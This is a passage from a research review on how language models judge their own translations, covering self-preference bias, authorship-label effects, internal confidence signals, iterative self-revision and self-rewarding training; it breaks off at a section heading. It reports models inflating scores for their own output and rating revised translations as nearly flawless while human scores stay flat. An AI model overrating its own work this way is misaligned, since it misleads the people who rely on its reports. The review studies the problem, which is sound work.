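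Another result supports this reading. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly each judge's probability was split between the two texts, and found that judges were about as unsure when their own text was in the pair as when another model's was. (The correlation between the two was 0.85.)

The negative differences do not show that GPT-4 judged its own summaries too harshly, because the summaries that replaced them came from later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, and may have lost by smaller margins. Each row is also based on only 59 to 173 summaries. Still, the original finding on summaries is no longer good evidence that judges favour text because they wrote it.

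The control did not remove self-preference in every case, and what remained was greater in larger models. On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no self-preference, but it was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. The texts compared were of roughly matched quality, so general uncertainty can't explain these figures. Recognition, familiar wording and shared errors could still explain them, because all three change when one model's answer replaces another's.

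### Do judges favour text they find predictable?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, because it is likely to generate such wording itself. Researchers often measure this familiarity as perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the words in a text. A prompted judge does not use these probabilities as its score, but its verdicts might still depend on them.

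Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared two models' answers to the same request. They first measured self-preference as the difference between two rates of agreement with people. GPT-4 agreed on 94.5% of the pairs in which people preferred its own answer and on 42.5% of those in which people preferred its rival's, a difference of 52 points. (This measure lacks the control for difficult pairs, so part of the difference may again be uncertainty.)

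The researchers then compared judges' choices with the perplexity of the answers, using six open models. Five tended to choose the answer that was more predictable to them, and in four this tendency was stronger than among people. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges voted for their own answers about as often as for other models' answers, so authorship seemed to add little beyond predictability.

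If evaluators generally prefer predictable text, a model can favour its own answers without recognising them, because those answers have low perplexity for it. The same mechanism would explain why models favour the output of related models, whose probabilities tend to be similar.

The evidence is correlational, however, because Wataoka and colleagues compared existing answers and did not rewrite any to make them more or less predictable. Predictable answers may also differ in length, format or correctness. The analysis excluded GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. Most of the other judges were weak models from 2023.

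*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested how far predictability accounts for family preference. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pair of families, with the answers presented in both orders. No model judged its own text, so self-recognition could not affect the result.

Awuni and colleagues first corrected a common way of measuring the bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. They kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The common method mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers, so most judges supported Qwen, including Qwen itself, and the Qwen judge appears to have a bias of 16 points. The Yi judge appears to have none, because Yi wrote the weakest answers.

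| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Mean support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) The average is 6.7 points, and the apparent contrast between Qwen and Yi disappears. On the 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, accounting for that verdict did not reduce the family preference.

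Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to that judge. On average, it gave each word piece in them about twice the probability it gave word pieces in other answers. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family preference fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. A separate measure of how similar the answers were in meaning and broad style did not predict the judges' votes.

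Awuni and colleagues call the 61% reduction in family preference descriptive because it does not establish that predictability causes that share of the preference. Some other feature, such as a way of organising an answer that a developer rewards in training, could make a text both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. Coefficients in this kind of model can also change when a variable is added, even one with no causal role. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer, and the test they recommend, which would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, has not yet been done.

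The judges were also very inconsistent, naming a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Gemma did so in 78.8%. The researchers scored these cases as ties, which keeps a habit of choosing the first answer from being mistaken for family preference but also hides any real preference in those pairs. Among consistent verdicts, the family effect was 21 points, but these pairs are not a representative sample.

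In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found self-preference among 12 models that wrote and judged image captions. They too suggest predictability as a cause but did not test it directly.

Familiar wording should still matter when a translation appears in a user's message. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers written by itself and four other models, placed in the model's turn, in the user's turn or outside any conversation. It measured how widely Llama spread its probability over possible next words. The spread was narrowest after Llama's own text in all three places, and narrower still when that text was in Llama's own turn. The base version of the model, from before post-training, showed neither effect. Starting a new conversation would therefore move a translation but leave it familiar to the model that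 wrote it. The experiment did not ask for judgments of quality, so it is unclear how much this affects scores.

### A taste that models share

A preference for familiar text does not necessarily favour one model over another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written texts. The models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

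The reanalysis adjusts for how much every judge liked a given model's text and how much a given judge liked model-written text in general. After this adjustment, the extra preference for the judge's own text was only 1.9 percentage points. Of the 120 ways to match five judges with five writers, 17 produce a figure at least as large, so chance could easily account for it. The two models from the same vendor showed no special preference for each other's text, which conflicts with Awuni and colleagues' results, perhaps because the tasks and models differ. The author declares a business interest in the question.

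A shared preference matters for translation because comparisons between models cannot reveal it. If all the models overrated machine translation in the same way, Xu and colleagues' measure of self-bias would be zero. The bias would appear only when people judged the translations or when the models compared machine translations with human ones.

### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the text

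Telling a judge who wrote a text can also influence its judgment. Panickssery and colleagues tested this briefly by telling judges which summary was their own and then swapping the labels. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these models on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

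*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prepared sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. All the selections drew on the same sentences, so no judge could favour its own phrasing.

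In the first experiment, the judges did not know who had made a selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. When they kept all ten judges and let the bias vary by judge, they again found no significant average effect, though the judges differed considerably. The average could be near zero because some judges favour themselves and others do the opposite.

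Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But a distinctive selection of ready-made sentences is familiar in a different way from predictable wording. Competing translations aim at the same meaning and differ mainly in wording, so the first experiment does not rule out Wataoka and colleagues' explanation for translation.

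The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored similarly in the first experiment. They then showed the judge each selection separately, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". They didn't name any model because the name "Claude" had raised scores in an earlier study, possibly through reputation.

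| Who had made the selection | Mean score when labelled as the judge's own | Mean score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label changed scores by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true. The true author made no difference, but this finding is weaker because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored alike.

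All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own work than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six judges raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. The text was identical under both labels, so this inflation of their own scores, or deflation of others', cannot come from difficulty, shared errors, familiar wording or recognition of the text. The result also does not establish that the judges became worse at telling better work from worse.

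The direction of the effect depended on the quality being scored. When the ten judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points and its novelty score by slightly more, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. The label had no significant effect on scores for expected effectiveness. For stories, its effect was largest on scores for originality and for how much the elements depended on one another, and smallest on scores for coherence. The label may influence judges less when they mark translation errors than when they score originality, because they have a source text to check against, but nobody seems to have tested this.

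A prompt that asks a model to check "your translation" supplies such a label, as does a conversation in which the model can see that it has just produced the text. Chae and colleagues' design would transfer to translation quite easily. A model would annotate the same translations under both labels, and researchers would compare its annotations with human ones. If the model marked fewer errors in both faulty and flawless translations when they were labelled as its own, the most likely explanation would be a higher threshold for reporting an error. If it missed more real errors but raised just as many false alarms, it would have become worse at telling good translations from bad ones.

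## Evidence that models carry usable signals about their own translation quality

In most of the experiments so far, a model judged a finished text. But a model that has just translated a sentence also has the probabilities it computed for every word it chose or rejected, and the internal states that produced them. If the model was uncertain between two readings of the source, the probabilities show it, while an outside judge sees only one fluent sentence. A model might therefore judge its own translations better than any other judge could, if these signals can be read.

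### Translation models that score their own output

*Competency-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a translator that checks whether the source can be recovered from its translation. After one part of the network translates as usual, another part uses the network's internal representation of the translation, without access to the source, to compute how probable the original source words are. A low probability suggests that the translation lost information. Training requires ordinary pairs of source sentences and translations, but no quality ratings.

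Three professional translators rated 200 of the model's translations in each of four language pairs. The model's own scores had an average correlation of 0.54 with the ratings, compared with 0.40 for the probability of the translation and 0.48 for COMET, even though COMET also had a human reference. COMET did better on English–German, with a correlation of 0.58 versus 0.52 for the self-scores. On Chinese–English texts from four unfamiliar fields, such as law and medicine, the self-scores still had correlations of 0.58 to 0.66.

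Translating the output back with a separate system and comparing the result with the source reached only 0.31 at best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the internal representations carry information that the finished text lacks, though the two methods also compare sentences differently. They did not test the model on other systems' translations, so the study does not show whether the model is better or worse at evaluating its own.

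Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained a translation model on quality labels from a separate metric. They scored 295.8 million English–German training pairs with MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that needs no reference translation, and sorted the scores into ten bins of equal size, labelled 0 to 9. In one version of the model, the label came after the translation in the training data, so the model learned to write a translation and then predict its bin.

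On the model's own translations, the median MetricX-QE score rose steadily with the predicted bin, and the model was good at detecting bad translations. The paper reports no correlation for this test, which scored the translations with the same metric that had supplied the labels. On other systems' translations from WMT 2023, the predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.21 for the model's perplexity and 0.63 for MetricX-QE.

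The predictions were less useful for choosing between translations. The model generated 1,024 candidates for each sentence, and the researchers kept the one with the best predicted label. COMET scores rose slightly compared with an ordinary translator, but human annotators gave the chosen translations an average MQM penalty of 2.07, compared with 1.81 for the ordinary translator. The paper does not mark this difference as statistically significant. When MetricX-QE chose from 1,024 candidates, the penalty fell to 1.50. With so many candidates, the model's imitation of MetricX-QE was evidently more likely than the original to score a poor translation highly.

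The labels did help when they came before the translation. Another version of the model was trained with the label beside the source, and asking it for a highest-quality translation lowered the penalty to 1.43. So the model had learned something about quality that it could use while translating, even though it ranked finished candidates poorly.

Tomani and colleagues' model is weak evidence about self-knowledge because it learned its quality judgments from MetricX-QE labels. A language model prompted to annotate translations has had no such training. The MetricX-QE labels were also for sentence pairs in the training data, so Tomani and colleagues' model never learned how MetricX-QE would score the model's own mistakes.

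### Why a good translation can have a low probability

A model's raw probability takes no extra computation to obtain, but it was a poor guide to quality in both studies. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) shows why with an example from Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, translating spoken Vietnamese into English. Whisper gave a high probability to the correct word "elephants" and a low one to "raccoons", which should have been "giraffes". At another point, it divided its probability between a comma, "like" and "such as". All three were reasonable, but none could receive a high probability because the probabilities must add up to one.

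Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the leading options. The method sorts the possible next word pieces from most to least probable and looks for sharp drops. For text translation, a drop from one probability, *p*ᵢ, to the next counts as sharp if

*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₊₁ > max(0.3 × *p*ᵢ, 0.1)

The leading group consists of all the words above the last sharp drop in probability. If the model chose a word from that group, the word's score is the group's total probability. Otherwise, its score is its own probability. The translation's score is the average of its word scores.

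Suppose a model translating *Ich werde anfangen* has written "I will" and gives "begin" a probability of 0.46, "start" 0.42 and "commence" 0.05. The drop from "begin" to "start" is only 0.04, which is too small to count. The drop from "start" to "commence" is 0.37, above the threshold of 0.126, and no later drop is large enough. "Begin" and "start" therefore form the leading group, and "begin" scores 0.88 instead of 0.46. "Commence" would keep its 0.05, although it is also correct.

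On English–German sentences from WMT 2022, this raised the correlation with quality from 0.20 to 0.37 for a small translation model and from 0.17 to 0.30 for a larger one, DeltaLM. Some of the gain may come from averaging, since the ordinary method multiplies the probabilities, which penalises long sentences. The gains were much smaller, from 0.11 to 0.13 and from 0.14 to 0.16, when the same two models marked single words in other systems' translations as good or bad, a task in which sentence length matters less.

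Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, added a second output layer to the model that scores each possible word separately, so "begin" and "start" can both score close to one. The layer learns from ordinary training texts without quality ratings, and its training avoids treating likely alternatives as wrong answers. For the small translation model, the correlation on the same WMT 2022 test rose to 0.59.

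### The same signals on other systems' translations

A translation model can also score other systems' translations by the probability it gives each word, as the metric Prism-src does. Dinh and Niehues (2025) scored translations from the best and worst systems at WMT 2022 this way. The average correlation was 0.21 for the small model and 0.26 for DeltaLM, both lower than on the models' own output.

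The two sets of figures use different standards, so they may not show the reverse of self-evaluation bias, as they appear to. Human annotators had scored the other systems' translations. The models' own translations had no human scores, so the researchers used XCOMET, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human reference. An automatic evaluator may agree more easily with another automatic evaluator than with people.

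The 2026 paper also reports results for COMETKiwi, a reference-free metric that produced none of the translations, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives average correlations for Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, on the four WMT 2024 language pairs common to both tests.

| Score | Tower's own translations, against XCOMET | Other systems' translations, against human scores |
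|---|---|---|
| Tower's raw probability | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Tower's leading options added up | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Tower's extra output layer | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.55 | 0.38 |

COMETKiwi's correlation falls by about a third, which authorship cannot explain. The change of standard and texts probably lowers Tower's correlations by a similar proportion. But Tower's correlations fall by more than half, which suggests that its signals are more informative about its own translations than about others.

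The evidence is not conclusive, because COMETKiwi had advantages in both columns. It belongs to the same family of metrics as XCOMET, and its training data included human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. On biomedical translations by other systems, where its training was less relevant, its average correlation with human scores was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for Tower's extra layer. Tower's signals are therefore also useful for other systems' translations, so much of what they measure cannot be knowledge that Tower has only about its own translations.

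### Whether a model knows more about itself than other models do

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that language models can judge their own answers. The models answered trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, then estimated the probability that one of their own answers was true. Answers rated above 50% by the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Larger models judged their answers better, and showing models several of their own alternative answers first helped on short questions.

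The same study found that the probabilities were unreliable and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between answers it classifies as right and wrong.

One test of self-knowledge used two equally large models trained on different data. Each was taught to predict, from a question alone, whether it would know the answer. On trivia questions that only one of the two could answer, each model gave slightly higher probabilities to the questions it could answer than to those only the other could (0.46 versus 0.41 for one model, 0.48 versus 0.41 for the other). Much of what the models had learned was apparently how hard a question is in general.

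*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also finds that models have little self-knowledge. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such tests hide a model's private knowledge of its own correctness because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal states as it read the question or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. They did give an advantage on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but it closed only about 5% of the gap to perfect prediction, and there was no advantage in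 mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues think their results arise because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on the problem. They did not test translation, but if they are right, a translation model may have some private evidence about whether it has learned a rare term or idiom, and little about whether it has handled a complicated sentence correctly.

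### Internal signals and stated verdicts

A model's internal states may contain evidence of an error that its stated verdict doesn't reflect. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, compared the two for translation. They used Aya23 and Llama3-70B translations from English into five languages, in which human annotators had marked the errors for WMT 2024. They took the internal signals from each model's probabilities and used separate prompts to have the same model state its confidence, either by listing doubtful passages or rating each word or word piece.

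Internal signals and stated confidence both detected errors only slightly better than chance. Average F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random marking. For Aya23, the best internal and stated scores were both 0.13. Llama reached 0.17 when it rated each word on a six-step scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", compared with 0.13 for its best internal signal. The two kinds of signal were only weakly correlated across words, at 0.17 or less on average, so combining them might catch more errors than either does alone.

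Where Llama's confidence was inaccurate, it tended to be too low, which is the opposite of score inflation. But the prompts did not identify the translation as the model's own, so the label effects that Chae and colleagues found could not arise. The study also has no results for one model marking the other's translations. Human annotators had already marked both models' output, so swapping the translations would provide the direct comparison that research on error annotation still lacks.

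Dinh and Niehues (2026) found a larger gap when they asked Tower and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to judge their own English–German translations. Tower's stated judgments correlated with XCOMET at 0.29, compared with 0.47 for its extra output layer. OLMo's correlations were 0.09 and 0.61. Both models are small and neither is a strong general-purpose judge, so the gap may be much smaller in leading models.

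Evidence from question answering and forecasting is mixed:

- *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could extract well-calibrated confidence from a model's internal states, although its stated forecasts were overconfident.
- *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by an answer better than whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness.
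- In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the two were about equally good at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for probabilities.
- *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found little to extract in the first place. Gemma 3 27B's internal states just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

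### Doubtful guesses and confident mistakes

These signals work best when a model has guessed. A model that has not learned a word usually spreads its probability over many options, so the low probability of its choice is a useful warning. If a model has learned only the literal meaning of an idiom, its probabilities will look the same as for a correct translation, and it will repeat the error every time. Zhang and colleagues' check has a similar weakness. "He has a tomcat" translates back into *Er hat einen Kater*, even if the German meant that he has a hangover.

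Adding up the probabilities of the leading options can hide a model's uncertainty about which meaning is right. Suppose a model gives "tomcat" a probability of 0.5, "hangover" 0.3 and every other word less than 0.05. Dinh and Niehues's rule groups the first two as leading options, so "tomcat" scores 0.8. The rule was meant for options that share a meaning, but it cannot detect when they don't.

Dinh and Niehues found a comparable failure in the smallest version of Whisper, which translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", the leading options were "are", "have" and "go", all common continuations unrelated to the source. Their method worked better on versions of Whisper that translated better.

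A model can have good internal signals and still inflate its own scores. A high correlation shows that the model ranks its own translations well, but it doesn't show that the model rates them fairly against a competitor's.

How much of this information reaches a prompted judge probably depends on whether it is asked in the same conversation that produced the translation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced stated confidence in question answering to a signal that forms as the model writes its answer and that the model retrieves when asked. If translation works the same way, a model asked to check its translation in the same conversation can draw on that signal, but it is also exposed to the blind spot that Tsui measured. A new conversation avoids the blind spot, but the model must then assess the translation from scratch. To keep the original probabilities, a developer must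 save them during translation or recompute them with the original prompt, as Marashian and colleagues did.

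## What happens when a model revises or trains on its own judgments

Developers often use a model's verdicts on translations to change its output. They ask the model to revise a translation until it finds no more errors, or they train it to produce more of what it scored highly. Both procedures select for high scores, so mistakes in the scores can end up in the translations, whereas a wrong verdict on a finished translation only misleads people who read the verdict.

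### Ten rounds of revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, on 100 sentences from each of four languages: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model translated a sentence into English, marked the errors in its translation, rewrote the translation to fix them and marked the new version. It kept the new version only if it had given that version a better score. The marking and rewriting continued for ten rounds. Scores followed MQM, on a scale from 0 down to −25.

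The researchers defined self-bias as

bias = mean of (model's score − true quality)

A model that gives its translations −7 on average when they deserve −15 has a bias of 8. An average can hide a lopsided pattern, since many small overestimates and a few large underestimates may cancel out. The study therefore also reports distance skewness. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the differences between the model's scores and the true ones, then

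distance skewness = 1 − Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / Σ|*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ|

where both sums run over all pairs. It is 0 when the differences lie symmetrically around zero, and 1 when the model overrates (or underrates) every translation by the same amount.

To estimate true quality in translation, the researchers mostly used the reference-based metric BLEURT. They converted its scores to the MQM scale by matching percentiles on 28,125 human-rated translations. The study's other two tasks had firmer standards. In one, a model had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and the researchers used a string search to check that it had used them all. In the other, they compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

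Bias in translation grew over the ten rounds for all six models, though GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the others. A graduate student annotated a sample of Yoruba–English translations that three of the models produced before and after the rounds.

| Model | Own score, first translation | Own score, after ten rounds | Human score, first translation | Human score, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
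| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

By the end, all three models rated their translations as nearly flawless, while the human scores had hardly changed. (The paper gives Gemini's initial bias as 9.62, but the scores in the table imply about 8.4.) In one sentence, GPT-4 mistranslated "four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic" as four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", and the score it gave itself rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

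The rule for accepting revisions explains part of this growth. Suppose a judge's scores contain random errors but no bias. If it keeps only the revisions that score higher, it will keep the ones it happened to overrate, and the average score will rise even if quality does not improve. An unrelated judge would have the same problem. The growth in bias is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, but good evidence that repeated self-revision produces misleading scores.

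The bias in the first translations arose before any such selection, but it could reflect general leniency. A small test suggests that leniency doesn't fully explain it. The researchers had three models score 100 Yoruba–English translations by Madlad400, a separate translation system, then paraphrase them and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. The bias of all three models rose after paraphrasing, mainly because the paraphrases were worse than the originals but the models rated them as better. A worse translation also leaves more room on the scale for overrating, which may account for part of the increase.

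Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic metric. In the word-list task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained all 30 words rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose much faster. A model can find a missing word by comparing its text with the list, but finding a mistranslation requires knowledge of Yoruba.

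Larger models were less prone to the bias. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 levelled off after the fifth round, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions became steadily more biased.

Outside feedback helped more. The researchers replaced the models' own error marks with those of InstructScore, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human reference. InstructScore gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. Translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then improved over five rounds, as measured by BLEURT, and GPT-4 corrected the rats to "4-month-old mice". The models could evidently repair many errors they had failed to find. However, they had more help than they would usually get in practice, since new texts rarely come with a reference.

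### Training models to revise

The models in that study are several generations old, and newer systems often learn to revise during training. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to translate a sentence and then improve the draft, using outside metrics to score the result. The paper shows six Finnish drafts of one English sentence about food waste: two from the untrained model, two from a model trained only to translate and two from the PEGRL model. The scores add COMETKiwi to chrF++, a variant of the chrF metric.

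Revision raised the average score for five of the six drafts, in one case from 0.91 to 1.18. The sixth draft was the best, at 1.28, and revision lowered its average to 1.23. In one revision of that draft, the model replaced a correct word with a misspelled one. A single sentence is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a model that revises also needs to recognise when a draft is already good.

*ReflectMT* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to revise its first translation. The model must label the translation as needing revision or not, and it can earn a reward for improvement only if it follows that label. A second stage of training teaches it to produce the better translation directly, so the finished system skips the revision.

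### From sampling and scoring to self-reward

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made training on self-assigned scores widely known. In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and learns from comparing the better ones with the worse ones. The updated model writes and scores the next set of answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which adapts the method to step-by-step reasoning, first trains the base model on examples of both solving and judging, because the loop needs both abilities from the start.

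Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the sampling and scoring steps on Yoruba–English translation but left out the training step. When Llama 2 7B wrote one translation per sentence, its bias was 8.75 points. When it wrote 32 and chose the one it scored highest, the bias was 20.9. The bias rose from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. As with revision, choosing the translation with the highest score favours overrated texts, which the model would then learn to imitate in training.

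Two later papers found limits to the original loop on general requests. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained this way won 26.74% of comparisons at first and 24.01% after further rounds, after adjusting for the advantage of longer answers. The paper suggests that longer answers had only made the model seem to improve.

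*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains why learning can stall. As a model improves, its better and worse answers become more alike. The size of each training update depends on the difference between them, so the updates shrink towards zero.

### A translator that learned from its own scores

The strongest evidence that self-reward can work comes from translation. In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. They gave it 13,130 sentences, half in English and half in Chinese, with no translations. The model wrote 16 translations of each sentence, and the same model scored each one from 0 to 100, given only the source and that translation. They prompted it to give zero to any output that was in the wrong language, contained several translations or added commentary. Correctly formatted output also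 received a fixed bonus.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each translation with the others of the same sentence:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Each update makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then translates and judges the next batch. The training run took about 17 hours on eight GPUs.

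Yang and colleagues repeated the training with other sources of reward. The table gives the average of two automatic metrics, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, over three test sets.

| Source of the reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model before training) | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| An unchanging copy of the base model | 86.75 | 83.96 |
| An unchanging Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.12 | 84.24 |
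| The model itself, updated as it trains | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| COMETKiwi | 87.90 | 86.75 |
| The model itself plus COMET | 88.00 | 87.19 |

(The paper also reports a run rewarded by COMET alone, but its figures are identical to those for Gemini 1.5 Pro in another table, so they are probably a copying error.)

By these metrics, the self-rewarded model beat several larger translation models, and beat GPT-4o on English–Chinese. It scored below the run rewarded by COMETKiwi, by 0.53 points on Chinese–English and 0.36 on English–Chinese. The COMETKiwi run had an advantage, since one of the metrics was a larger version of COMETKiwi.

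Much of the improvement probably came from getting the base model to use abilities it already had. Showing the untrained model one example translation raised its XCOMET score on Chinese–English from 79.52 to 89.39, about three quarters of the way to the trained model's 92.64. On English–Chinese, one example produced about half of the gain. Further examples added almost nothing, so the rest of the gain required training.

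Yang and colleagues suggest that the model judged better than its unchanging copy because learning to translate also improved its judging. Alternatively, training may have taught it to follow the output format that the judging and translation prompts share. The researchers did not track how accurately the model judged its own translations during training, so the explanation remains uncertain.

People judged only a small part of the results. Two bilingual annotators rated 200 translations in each direction and gave the self-rewarded model higher average scores than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (85.65 vs. 82.90 for English–Chinese and 91.05 vs. 89.69 for Chinese–English). These differences are about 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations, and the paper reports no significance test for them. The annotators did not compare self-reward with outside rewards.

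The method's results also depended on the model's proficiency in the language. In further runs with 3,000 sentences per language, the COMETKiwi score rose from 16 to 79 for English–Kazakh but only from 15 to 23 for English–Gujarati. Part of the Kazakh gain may come from the model learning to answer in Kazakh at all. The small Gujarati gain is consistent with the model being too weak in Gujarati to judge which of its translations are better.

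The judge scored some translations too high and others too low. It gave 100 to an awkward Chinese sentence about a television network's audience, which the researchers thought deserved about 85. It gave 80 to a correct translation about an American passenger because it marked the passenger's country as missing. Training still succeeded, which raises the question of what kinds of error it can tolerate.

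### Which biases affect training

An example with invented scores shows how GRPO treats different mistakes. A model writes three translations, A, B and C, which deserve scores of 80, 70 and 60.

| Invented scores for A, B and C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 80, 70, 60 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| All inflated by ten points: 90, 80, 70 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
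| An error in C missed: 80, 70, 85 | +0.27 | −1.34 | +1.07 |

Adding ten points to every score raises the mean by ten and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the updates are identical. Shen and colleagues prove this for any constant. Uniform score inflation therefore does no harm here unless the scores reach the maximum. If all three translations score 100, the scores no longer differ and the model learns nothing from them.

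In the last row, C contains an error that the model fails to detect, so the model scores it 85 instead of 60. C now has the largest positive advantage, so training makes C more likely and B less likely, even though C is the worst translation.

A model's preference for its own output over other models' output cannot affect this kind of training, because all the candidates come from the same model. Its preferences among those candidates still matter. If a judge favours predictable wording, as Wataoka and colleagues found judges do with chat answers, training will make the translations more predictable whether or not that improves them.

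The effect of a shared error depends on how often it occurs. If every candidate translates *Kater* as "tomcat" when it means "hangover", and the judge accepts this, the mistake inflates every score equally and cancels out, so training leaves it in place without making it more likely. But if 10 of the 16 candidates contain "tomcat" and the judge scores those higher, each update makes the error more common. After enough training, the model may no longer produce the correct translation at all.

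Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 91, 90 and 90 give advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, although the one-point difference may be noise. Strong translators often produce several acceptable versions of a sentence, so this may be common.

### Self-reward that rises and then collapses

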